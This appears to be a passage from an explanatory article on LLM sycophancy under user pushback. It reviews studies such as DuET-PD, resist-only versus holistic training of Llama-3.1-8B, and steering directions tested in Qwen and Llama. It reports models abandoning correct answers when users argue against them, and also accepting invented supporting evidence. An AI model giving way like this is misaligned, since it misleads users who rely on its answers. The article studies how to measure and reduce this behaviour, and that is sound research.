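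A model can recover without using good judgment. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls flips *regressive* sycophancy and recoveries *progressive* sycophancy. Its tests use invented support for both right and wrong answers, so a model can reach the right answer by trusting a paper that doesn't exist.

Because of this ratio, it also matters which answers users challenge. Kassin and colleagues recommend that police have evidence against a suspect before interrogating him, because questioning fewer innocent people produces fewer false confessions. Similarly, a user who challenges only doubtful answers gives the model fewer chances to abandon a correct one.

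### Training a model to resist

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested whether training can help a model resist wrong arguments without making it reject correct ones. Their framework, DuET-PD, uses 2,246 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. If the model's first answer is right, a simulated user spends three rounds arguing for a wrong one. If the first answer is wrong, the user argues for the right one.

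All nine models in the main test are now old. GPT-4o did best on the knowledge questions, but its accuracy fell from 55.85% to 27.32% under misleading persuasion. It kept about 49% of its correct answers. The paper at one point gives that share as 27.32%, which is the model's accuracy over all the questions.

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of better and worse replies. "Resist-only" training rewarded it for rejecting misleading arguments, while "holistic" training also rewarded it for accepting corrections. They compared both methods with a prompt telling the model to be cautious. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many answers would be right after three rounds if the user disputed every answer.

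| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Ratio | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge:** original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 1.0 | 63% |
| Cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 1.0 | 64% |
| Resist-only training | 14.4% | 6.6% | 2.2 | 43% |
| Holistic training | 89.4% | 73.5% | 1.2 | 66% |
| **Safety:** original | 71.7% | 94.2% | 0.8 | 24% |
| Cautious prompt | 87.3% | 81.1% | 1.1 | 38% |
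| Resist-only training | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8 | 90% |
| Holistic training | 70.3% | 14.0% | 5.0 | 84% |

After resist-only training, the model almost never changed its answers. On knowledge questions it had the best ratio but the worst final accuracy, because it started with many mistakes and rejected most corrections. A high ratio isn't enough if the model hardly ever changes an answer, just as an interrogation method isn't useful if it rarely gets a confession from anyone.

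On safety questions, resist-only training gave the best final accuracy. Both kinds of training had raised the model's initial accuracy on these questions from 72% to about 90%, leaving few mistakes for a user to correct. How firm a model should be therefore depends on how often its first answer is right.

Holistic training worked well on safety questions, but the model still lost 73.5% of its right answers on knowledge questions. This is probably because it lacked the knowledge to distinguish good corrections from bad ones, since it initially got only about 37% of those questions right. The training and test questions also came from the same two collections and used the same kinds of argument, so the safety result might not carry over to ordinary conversations.

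The closest successor from 2026 is *Hearing is Believing?*, which trains models that take audio input. Its 5,000 examples also combine both aims, but three-quarters target resistance to misleading feedback and only a quarter target correction. Given the results for Llama, that balance could matter a great deal.

### Looking for a switch inside the model

If a model's internal activity shows that it is about to give way, developers might be able to intervene without retraining it. Researchers often look for a *direction*, a pattern of activity that grows stronger before a behaviour occurs. They can then try to suppress the behaviour by subtracting the pattern, a technique called *steering*.

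Aamir and Bin Adil looked for such a direction in their two small models just before the models replied to pushback. They compared cases where a model flipped with cases where it kept its answer to the same question. They scored each candidate direction by how often it ranked a random flip above a random non-flip, so 50% is chance. In an early test on Qwen, one direction scored 81% on the data used to find it, but 53% on questions left out of the search.

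With more data, the best directions reached 58% in Qwen and 55% in Llama, below the 70% minimum for usefulness that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance. The same method could tell perfectly whether the user had pushed back, so it could find a clear signal. The result doesn't rule out a more complicated signal, one elsewhere in the model, or one in larger models.

*Room to Reconsider* found a steering direction that worked in Qwen3-4B, but it had the same drawback as resist-only training. When the model answered without reasoning first, steering reduced the flip rate from 6.1% to zero and the recovery rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model's accuracy after pushback didn't improve.
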